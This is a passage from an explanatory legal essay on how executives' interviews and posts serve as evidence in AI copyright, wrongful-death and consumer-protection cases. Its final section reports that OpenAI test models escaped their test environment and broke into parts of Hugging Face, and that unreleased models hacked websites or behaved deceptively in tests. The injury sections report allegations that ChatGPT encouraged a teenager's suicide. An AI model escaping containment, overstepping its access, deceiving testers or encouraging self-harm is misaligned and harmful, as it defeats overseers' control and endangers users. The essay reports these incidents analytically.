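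Mostaque's claim can't be literally true if he meant the five billion images the artists describe. Two gigabytes divided among five billion images leaves less than half a byte for each, too little to store one letter of text. A model can still memorise some images, particularly ones that appear many times in its training data. DeviantArt pointed out that a study the artists cite, led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, found only 109 near-copies after testing 350,000 of the most duplicated images. The artists dispute what the numbers imply, and Orrick declined to resolve that dispute on a motion to dismiss.

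Mostaque presumably wanted to impress people with how much his model could do. His boast became an allegation that a judge had to take seriously before anyone had checked his figures. Stability can later correct it with evidence from engineers, but it will be awkward for the company to argue that its own chief executive misdescribed its main product.

On 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, at the artists' request and over Stability's opposition, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He will also consider at that hearing whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class. He has not set a trial date, and all four companies still face copyright claims. The hearing will take place more than three years after Orrick relied on Mostaque's remark.

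### Holz's list and Holz's interviews

Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, released what he called "our style list" on Discord, the chat platform where Midjourney's generator operates. It was a link to a spreadsheet with the names of 4,700 artists, including five of the plaintiffs. Those five brought claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, arguing partly that consumers would think they had endorsed Midjourney.

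Midjourney asked Orrick to consider more of the conversation, including a message in which Holz said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering", a fantasy card game. Judges often allow this, but Orrick refused because Midjourney wanted the extra messages to dispute the artists' version of the facts, which he had to accept at that stage. He added that Midjourney did not deny that Holz had released and promoted the list.

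The list is better evidence than Mostaque's boast in one respect, because it matters little whether Holz was right about what Midjourney could imitate. The artists' complaint is that he used their names to promote a product, and he did that by posting the list. Mostaque was describing something his company had done, and his description may have been inaccurate. But the list wasn't Orrick's only reason for letting the endorsement claim proceed. Midjourney had allegedly also used the artists' names in its online showcase of users' pictures.

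Disney and Universal relied on Holz's interviews when they sued Midjourney in June 2025. According to Georgetown Law's summary of the complaint, the studios accuse the company of mass piracy and ask the court to stop it from offering its service without copyright protections. They mainly allege direct infringement. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they allege secondary infringement as an alternative in case Midjourney blames its subscribers.

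The complaint quotes a 2022 interview in which Holz spoke of taking in "all the text it can, all the images it can". He appears to have been describing how big AI models in general get their data, but MLex's *Hollywood studios join copyright battles against GenAI by suing Midjourney* (2025) and IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025) both reported the remark as an admission about his own company. A general description would still cover Midjourney, but it sounds less like a confession, and Midjourney's lawyers would certainly want a jury to hear the surrounding sentences.

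A second answer is probably more damaging. According to DIGIT, Holz said that Midjourney had not sought permission, because there was no practical way to collect a hundred million pictures and "know where they're coming from". He was talking about his own company, and the answer suggests that he had at least considered the problem of permission. The studios could use it to argue that any infringement was wilful. Midjourney could reply that Holz was describing a practical difficulty, and that someone who honestly believes training is lawful has no reason to ask for permission.

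No known ruling in the Disney case relies on either remark. In late September 2026 the parties were still exchanging evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge had just approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to copy the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. Once those lawyers can search the data for Darth Vader, they will hardly need an interview to prove that Midjourney copied him. The interviews were most useful for that purpose in 2025, when the studios couldn't see the data.

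The remarks may still help prove some kinds of intent. Midjourney has asked the court to narrow the case because of *Cox v. Sony*. The studios answered that the decision leaves room for claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Holz's two answers don't help much with such claims, because he was talking about the pictures Midjourney had collected. A post in which he encouraged users to generate the studios' characters would help more.

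### Amodei's private phrase in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The best-known phrase in AI copyright litigation was private. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over its use of their books, and Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the following June. His *Order on Fair Use* (2025) held that fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, covered training Claude on the books and scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. Fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library.

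Early in the ruling, Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but preferred to steal them to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", in Dario Amodei's words. Because the phrase came from an exhibit, it is not an informal statement in the sense used here. It is also easy to misquote. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* puts both "steal" and "slog" in quotation marks while describing Anthropic's internal emails. In the ruling, "steal" is Alsup's own word, and he attributes only the slog phrase to Amodei. The Guild represents authors, so it was not a neutral reader.

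The phrase played a small part in Alsup's reasoning. He explained that fair use depends on what a copier does with a work, and that what the copier "says or thinks or feels" matters only as evidence of that. He used the phrase, along with other internal language, to help show that Anthropic was building a general research library. But he wrote that the company's bad faith was "not the basis for this decision". Stronger evidence of the library's purpose was that Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them.

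Bad faith could have mattered a great deal at the next stage, because Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages, including damages for wilful infringement. In August he refused to delay it, although Anthropic faced possible damages in the billions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* (2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

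Nobody has shown that the phrase affected the settlement. The deal came to roughly $3,000 a book for about half a million books. Statutory damages would have started at about $375 million and could have reached $15 billion for ordinary infringement or $75 billion for wilful infringement. Anthropic therefore had good reason to settle even if it was confident that a jury would not find wilfulness.

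A jury would also have had better evidence of wilfulness than Amodei's phrase. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded at least five million books from a site that he knew held pirated copies, according to Alsup. The company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but kept them. Amodei's phrase is more ambiguous, because a dislike of licensing negotiations could lead a company either to pirate books or to buy them. Alsup used the phrase again when he described how Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain books with as little of the slog as possible. Turvey's team ended up buying print books in bulk, which was lawful.

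Alsup's description of Anthropic's motives was not a final finding. Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so he read the evidence in the authors' favour. A jury might have taken a kinder view of the phrase, but the case settled before trial.

### Altman's "her"

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. That day Sam Altman posted one word, "her", the title of a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson. A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She found one of the product's voices, Sky, "eerily similar" to her own, and took Altman's post as a hint that the likeness was intentional. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said it had cast a different actress before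 approaching Johansson and had never meant the voice to resemble hers.

California law sometimes protects the sound of a person's voice, which copyright doesn't. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, and her manager refused. The agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The Ninth Circuit held that a seller may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000. Johansson is known mainly for acting, so a court would have to extend the rule to a speaking voice, which would not be a large step.

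Altman's post could help show whether any imitation was deliberate. If he was thinking of Johansson's performance when he promoted the product, a jury might infer that OpenAI had wanted a voice like hers. His two approaches to her would support that inference, because Ford's agency had also asked the star first.

The timing of Altman's post limits its value as evidence. In Midler's case, the advertisement's makers gave the backing singer her instructions before she recorded the song. Altman posted months after OpenAI had cast Sky, so his post is evidence of what he was thinking in May 2024. He may also have meant only that people could now talk to a computer as they do in the film. Casting notes from 2023 would be much better evidence for either side. OpenAI's account would be badly damaged if the notes showed that it wanted somebody who sounded like Johansson, and supported if they contained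 no reference to her.

The post might be more useful as evidence for a claim of false endorsement, like the one the artists brought against Midjourney. Such a claim depends on whether the public was likely to think Johansson had approved the product. A chief executive naming her film on launch day makes that more likely, whatever he intended.

Johansson's lawyers wrote to OpenAI, but she didn't sue in the months after the company withdrew the voice. California generally allows about two years for claims of this kind, so a suit filed now would probably be too late.

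### Altman on Apple's allegations

Apple sued OpenAI in early July 2026, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, according to PYMNTS's *Musk and Altman Sling Scam Accusations Following Apple Lawsuit* (2026). A company is generally liable for using somebody else's trade secret if it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret had come to it improperly. Apple's 40-page complaint names two former employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, and alleges misconduct "at an institutional level". It also alleges that people carried Apple prototypes into show-and-tell sessions. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a company that loses engineers there has to sue afterwards over what they took.

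In September Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that he was a "mega Apple fanboy" and that the lawsuit had made him very sad. He recalled thinking, "Man, this sounds egregious. Someone must have done something badly." He added that OpenAI didn't want other companies' intellectual property, or people who would bring it in. *Sam Altman calls himself a mega Apple fanboy* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had by then asked the court to dismiss the case.

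Apple could probably get the remark admitted, but it would be weak evidence that anyone stole anything. Altman was reacting to Apple's account, so using his shock to prove that account would be circular. The second sentence, about someone having done something badly, is more awkward for OpenAI because it sounds like a conclusion, but he presented it as a first impression and didn't say who he meant. The remark would be much stronger evidence if he had said that he saw an Apple prototype at a meeting.

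The remark shows that Altman knew about the allegations, which could matter if OpenAI went on using Apple's secrets after July. But it adds almost nothing on that point, because the complaint had already given OpenAI notice. The remark could help Apple more if OpenAI argued that the alleged conduct, even if it happened, was normal for engineers who change jobs, because Apple's lawyers could then quote OpenAI's chief executive calling it egregious.

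No known Apple filing quotes the remark. The July complaint couldn't have quoted it, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss looks mainly at the complaint. If the case survives and Altman has to testify, Apple's lawyers will probably ask what he did after that first reaction, including whether he ordered an investigation and whom he spoke to. His answers could be much more useful to them than the interview.

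## Injury and death claims: remarks as proof that a risk was known

Families who sue AI companies over a death often try to show that the company's leaders knew the product was dangerous and released it anyway. As in the copyright cases, their lawyers search interviews and posts for evidence of what a chief executive knew. The stakes are higher here because a jury that finds a leader knowingly ignored a danger may award damages to punish the company as well as to compensate the family.

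### When knowledge matters

Most of these suits combine several claims. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A company only has to guard against harm it could reasonably have foreseen, so one whose chief executive described a danger in advance will struggle to call it unforeseeable. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company should have told users about the danger. In a design defect claim, a jury may have to decide whether the product itself was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

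A plaintiff can often win compensation without proving that anyone at the company knew of the danger. Manufacturers in California, for instance, must warn of risks that were known or knowable given the science of the time, so published research may be enough. Actual knowledge matters most for punitive damages.

Section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows punitive damages if the plaintiff proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or later approved the wrongdoing, or knowingly employed a dangerous person. The California Supreme Court held in *White v. Ultramar* (1999) that a managing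 agent must have real authority over company policy.

Suppose an engineer notices that his company's chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine in long conversations. He tells nobody, and a user overdoses. The company may owe the user compensation for the engineer's carelessness, but probably not punitive damages, because nobody senior knew. Now suppose the chief executive had told a podcast host, "It gets doses wrong in long chats, but people love the long chats." The user's lawyer could use that remark to show that an officer knew of the danger and why he left it alone. The lawyer would still have to prove that the company did too little, because a company that works hard to reduce a known risk isn't disregarding it.

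### Shazeer's interviews in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both had worked.

Her lawyers quoted Shazeer as saying he left Google because large companies faced "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun and he wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. They were suggesting that the founders had left a cautious company to release a risky product. That is a fair reading, but brand risk is the risk of embarrassing the company, and Google may have feared a rude chatbot as much as a dangerous one. The remarks don't show that Shazeer knew a teenager might come to depend on a character and harm himself.

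In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that she rejected the companies' free speech defence at that stage because they hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* adds that she kept Google in the case partly because it had given the start-up access to its cloud infrastructure. Neither reason depends on what Shazeer told interviewers. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia hadn't properly alleged outrageous conduct. The interviews would probably have helped most with that claim if the judge had found them shocking.

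The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would bring more suits, but warned that early wins might offer plaintiffs false hope. The case didn't test his warning because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms. Shazeer's remarks were quoted, but there is no sign that the judge relied on them, and outsiders can't tell whether they raised the settlement amount.

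Meanwhile, Garcia (2025) also used the remarks when she testified to a Senate committee that September. She cited two podcasts on which Shazeer had appeared in 2023 and recalled his joke that Character.AI was meant to replace "your mom", not Google. Senators could react to the joke without deciding what it proved about the app's safety, a question a trial judge might have raised.

### Altman's remarks in *Raine v. OpenAI*

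Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August and amended their complaint in October. *Raine v. OpenAI*, the amended complaint by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him practical information about suicide. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

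The most serious allegations against Altman concern his decisions. According to the complaint, he moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to the day before a Google event in May 2024. The lawyers say this cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If the Raines prove this, they will have shown an officer's own acts, as section 3294 requires. His interviews will then matter mainly as evidence of what he was thinking.

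On the day Adam died, Altman told an audience at the TED conference that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". The Raines' lawyers describe this as an excuse for releasing a product too early. The shared date proves nothing, though it would move a jury. Altman was defending gradual release as a way to find faults, and a company can release products gradually and still test each one properly. The remark would do more damage if the Raines found that users' feedback had already alerted OpenAI to cases like Adam's, because Altman, having praised learning from users, could hardly say that nobody had read the reports.

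The lawyers also cite Altman's statement that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". They present it as an admission that OpenAI had actual knowledge of specific dangers, but it is much weaker evidence than that. Altman was speaking on a podcast in July 2025, three months after Adam's death, and he meant that OpenAI hadn't figured out whether these chats should have the legal confidentiality that covers talks with a therapist. The remark shows that he knew young people were confiding in ChatGPT, and he had probably known it for some time, but it doesn't show that he knew what ChatGPT was telling them.

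In September 2025 Altman told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He started from a worldwide figure of 15,000 suicides a week and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, because about a tenth of the world did. The estimate therefore does not depend on whether ChatGPT harmed anyone, but the Raines' lawyers treat his remark as agreement that OpenAI faces an epidemic.

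Another remark from the same interview may be more useful to the Raines. Altman said that OpenAI writes its Model Spec, a long set of rules for its models, so that people can see "how we intend for the model to behave". Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The Model Spec that replaced them required ChatGPT to give distressed users space to feel heard, to offer crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". Altman's remark makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that this wording didn't reflect its intentions. But OpenAI can rely on the remark too, because a later version of the Model Spec also prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

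OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it blamed his "misuse" of the product, said he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These arguments are mostly about causation, so a jury that accepted them might never have to decide what Altman knew.

Other plaintiffs have sued Altman personally, including Allan Brooks, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025), and Kristie Carrier, who sued over the death of Alice Carrier in Tech Justice Law Project's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026). Carrier makes the same seven claims as the Raines. No known ruling in these cases relies on Altman's remarks.

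### Florida's demand for public statements

Prosecutors have also taken an interest in OpenAI's public statements. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into whether the company was responsible for ChatGPT's role in a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. ChatGPT allegedly advised the suspect on weapons, timing and location, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Uthmeier later extended the investigation to a killing at the University of South Florida.

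Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's office subpoenaed OpenAI's internal policies and training materials on users' threats, and its policies on reporting crimes. The office also sought organisation charts for three dates and every public statement about the shooting, including press releases and media interviews, according to its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

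Prosecutors could have collected the press releases themselves, but making OpenAI produce them provides a complete set that the company can't easily disown and that prosecutors can compare with the internal documents. Statements about the shooting can't directly prove that OpenAI foresaw it, because the company made them afterwards. The policies and charts are more promising evidence, since the earliest chart dates from 13 months before the shooting and could show who was responsible for handling threats.

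OpenAI's first response shows why prosecutors might still want the statements. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, called the shooting a tragedy and said the company was not responsible. She said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available in public sources (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also said ChatGPT had not encouraged illegal activity. Prosecutors can now check that account against the chat logs.

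Florida has also filed a civil suit, partly under its consumer-protection law, that seeks to hold Altman personally liable. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges the defendants' public statements "upon personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", which roughly means that it believes the rest but doesn't know it firsthand. Before discovery, a leader's public remarks may be the only evidence of his thinking that an outsider can check.

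### What a jury heard from Musk in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury has considered a chief executive's remarks in a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

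Elon Musk said in a 2017 TED talk that in about two years Tesla owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove them. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* also cites his boast about "superhuman sensors". But in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found no evidence that McGee had heard or read any of Musk's statements about the car. McGee didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. Bloom dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim but sent the design defect and failure-to-warn claims to trial.

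Tesla then tried to keep Musk's remarks from the jury. In a second order in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that the remarks could help jurors decide what an ordinary consumer would have expected Autopilot to do. For that purpose, it didn't matter whether McGee had heard them. She let Tesla object at trial to any remark that was clearly about future cars. She also excluded Robert Sumwalt's testimony that Musk had once hung up on him. Sumwalt had headed the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody had shown why Musk ended the call, so jurors would have had to guess whether he disdained safety regulators.

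Each side accused the other of distorting what Musk had said. Tesla's lawyers complained that the plaintiffs kept using his predictions about full autonomy and that their closing argument described a company-wide misinformation campaign. The lawyers pointed out that Musk had also warned that Autopilot didn't respond to traffic lights or stop signs. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), the court at one point called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking his statements out of context.

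In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

It is tempting to see the $200 million as the price of Musk's boasts. However, in its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) says that Bloom ruled at the close of evidence that the plaintiffs couldn't use his statements to prove that it deserved punishment. McGee had never heard them, so they hadn't caused the crash. The jury also had other reasons to be angry. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding crash data, and one of their own experts, Mary Cummings, later told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. (Tesla denies one.)

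There was also better evidence than Musk's remarks that Tesla knew of the risk. In the three months that McGee owned the car, its systems recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and Tesla didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Those records showed a particular driver misusing Autopilot, whereas Musk's talk about sleeping passengers was a prediction.

Jurors may have confused the two uses of Musk's words. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports Tesla's argument that they did, and that the mentions of Musk misled them. In February 2026, Bloom refused to throw out the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). She had admitted Musk's remarks as evidence of what consumers expected. It is impossible to know whether the jury would have found a defect without the remarks, since it also saw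 Tesla's promotional videos.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Uthmeier, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the Chamber filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports Uthmeier's argument that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. If the court won't overturn the verdict, he wants punitive damages cut to three times the net compensation, or roughly $129 million if "net" means Tesla's share. OpenAI's lawyers may well quote his position, though it doesn't strictly contradict his suit against Altman.

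A California case came closer to treating Musk's words as the wrong itself. Jovani Maldonado, 15, died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his family's pickup truck. In March 2025 Judge Rebekah Evenson ruled that a jury could decide whether Musk had made fraudulent statements that led the driver to believe Autopilot could drive itself, according to a law firm's article, *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*. Section 3294 allows punitive damages for fraud by an officer, so a finding that Musk's statements had misled the driver could have been very expensive for Tesla. Tesla settled before a jury could consider the claim.

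### General warnings and claims that a fault is fixed

AI leaders often warn that their own technology is dangerous. In May 2023, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. In a bereaved family's lawsuit, the statement would be poor evidence that he knew ChatGPT could kill, because he could believe that a future AI might escape human control without knowing that the current one gives bad answers to a lonely teenager.

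A remark is better evidence of knowledge if it describes the fault that caused the injury and if the speaker knew of the fault in time to act. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". This is much closer than Altman's warnings to part of what the Raines say happened to Adam, although their lawyers also argue that ChatGPT often gave him no warning even at the start.

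OpenAI wrote in the post that it had learned of the problem "over time", which could mean before or after Adam's death in April 2025. The Raines' lawyers point to test results that OpenAI published earlier in the same month as the post. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm category when testers asked a single question, but 73.5 percent in longer conversations. If OpenAI had run the longer test before Adam died, the internal record would be much stronger evidence than any of Altman's interviews. If OpenAI had published the same post in 2024, it would have counted as a warning, at least to the people who read it.

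Altman was more specific on 14 October 2025, when he posted on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate" the serious problems, so it would soon "safely relax" most of the limits. He promised a new version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, and said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The Raines' lawyers called the post a "victory lap" in their amended complaint. They argued that OpenAI had never really made ChatGPT restrictive and that GPT-4o was still available to minors.

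Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI wasn't loosening any mental health policies. In the original post, he had also used the word "mitigate", which means only to reduce a problem. Both points would help him against an accusation of lying. But "safely" is a stronger word, and a parent could reasonably have taken the post to mean that the most serious risks had passed.

The post is of limited use to the Raines because Altman wrote it six months after Adam died, when he could hardly have denied knowing about the problem. It could matter much more to a family whose child came to harm afterwards. Their lawyers could argue that an officer of the company knew of the danger, told the public it was under control and relaxed the restrictions anyway. They would then ask what test results he had seen by 14 October. If the results showed that ChatGPT was still failing users in crisis, the post would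 be strong evidence of the conscious disregard that section 3294 describes. If they showed a real improvement, the post would help OpenAI, because a chief executive who honestly relies on good tests isn't consciously disregarding safety.

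## Consumer protection: when a remark counts as deceiving the public

A consumer-protection agency can act on Altman's post about relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions without needing an injured user or proof that he knew he was wrong. A family suing over the post would have to link OpenAI's conduct to one person's injury.

### The FTC's test

The FTC defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, a definition it set out in a letter to a congressional committee (FTC, 1983). Spoken claims count as well as written ones, and the agency doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

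Because the test assumes a reasonable consumer, a company isn't liable for every silly misunderstanding. The letter's example is the few people who believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

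A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company wouldn't bother to make them otherwise. It also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material.

Under this test, a remark can be deceptive even if the executive made an honest mistake. In the copyright and injury cases, by contrast, lawyers mostly wanted remarks as proof of what the executives knew.

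Suppose the head of a company that sells a homework chatbot makes three remarks on a parenting podcast. The first is "It never discusses self-harm with a child." If the company's logs show that it sometimes does, the FTC has a strong case, because the claim is express, concerns safety, and would matter to parents. The company couldn't rely on a warning deep in its terms of use, because the letter says that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. It would also be vulnerable if it had never checked the logs, since the FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

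Next he says, "We'll always put children first." Nobody can measure that, so on its own it is probably puffery. However, the FTC judges "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", and a vague promise can make a specific claim beside it more convincing. The letter also allows the FTC to act on an opinion the speaker doesn't honestly hold, so the promise would look much worse if he had decided that morning to close the child-safety team.

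His last remark, "In two years it'll be safer than a human tutor," is a forecast and the hardest of the three to challenge. Parents who subscribe today aren't buying the product of two years from now, and nobody can yet show that he is wrong. The FTC would have to argue that the forecast implies something about the present, perhaps that the company already has test results to support it. The FTC would have an easier case if he had told parents to pay for two years in advance.

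Real remarks are often harder to classify. Altman promoted GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the civil suit that also names Altman personally, lists the line as marketing, alongside posts that encourage people to use ChatGPT for their health and advertisements in which it helps run a 2,000-acre farm. OpenAI could reasonably call the line puffery.

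The FTC has rejected that defence for similar boasts. Its 1983 letter describes a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". The FTC decided that buyers would take the phrase seriously because of the exaggerated claims around it. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC objected that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

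"Ph.D. level" is easier to test than "miracle" because AI developers routinely give their models graduate-level exam questions. OpenAI may well have scores to support the boast, which could help it. But a high exam score wouldn't show that the model gives reliable medical advice, and some users could reasonably have taken the boast to mean that it does.

### When an interview counts as advertising

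The FTC can police only commercial speech. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) says it identifies such speech using factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The company had paid to publish what looked like an opinion piece about research on smoking and heart disease. The factors include whether the speech refers to a particular product, whether it describes the product's qualities and whether the speaker has a financial motive.

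By those standards, a launch-day post that names a chatbot and praises its accuracy is clearly commercial. An essay about whether AI could destroy humanity mostly isn't, even if the attention helps the writer's company. Interviews are less clear, because a journalist chooses the questions and nobody pays for the space. In a case against POM Wonderful, a maker of pomegranate juice, FTC staff challenged media interviews along with the company's advertisements, but the commission's 2013 finding against POM rested on the advertisements. A company can still turn an executive's interview into advertising by putting a clip of it on the product page.

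### Altman's "end of the world" remark in two state suits

States have their own consumer-protection laws, and Florida's defines deception almost as the FTC does. Florida filed its complaint in June 2026. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users about its chatbot's safety, according to Curi. Such suits can be very expensive. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

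Texas followed on 23 October with a suit that also names Altman. Its complaint opens with his 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, notes that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was in a close Senate race at the time. She also quotes a passage accusing OpenAI of a "web of deceit" that is almost identical to one in Florida's complaint. Florida had also used the 2015 remark, and its lawyers wrote that such a cavalier attitude "is no joke", anticipating the defence that Altman was joking.

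Altman's remark that AI might end the world fits a deception claim badly, because people who heard it were, if anything, less likely to think his product was safe. The states can answer that few parents heard the remark, and that parents did see OpenAI's assurances about teenagers. Even so, he made the remark seven years before ChatGPT existed, and he was talking about AI in general.

The remark might matter more when a court sets the penalty. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was deceptive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is much better evidence of wilfulness than the remark. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's complaint quotes the report's warning that the model might produce content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". The report describes a specific fault in a named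 model, and OpenAI published it two years before the shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI can reply that it disclosed the fault rather than hiding it, although few ordinary users read technical reports.

So far, Altman's remarks have only been quoted in these suits. No known ruling has decided whether any of them deceived consumers.

### What the FTC wants from Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began its inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the inquiry started before OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Other incidents followed, in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

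The document demands that Anthropic and OpenAI received in October run to more than 50 pages each. According to Curi, they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. When the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Curi notes that Anthropic had already warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny.

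None of the reporting on the inquiry says an executive's post, interview or essay is at issue. The demands are not public, and the agency has said little beyond confirming that it is looking for possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Informal remarks could still become relevant. The FTC has asked for both marketing materials and incident records. With both, its lawyers could compare what a company told the public with what its engineers had seen. If an executive said in June that the company's test models couldn't reach the internet, and an internal report from May described one that had, the lawyers would ask the executive about it.

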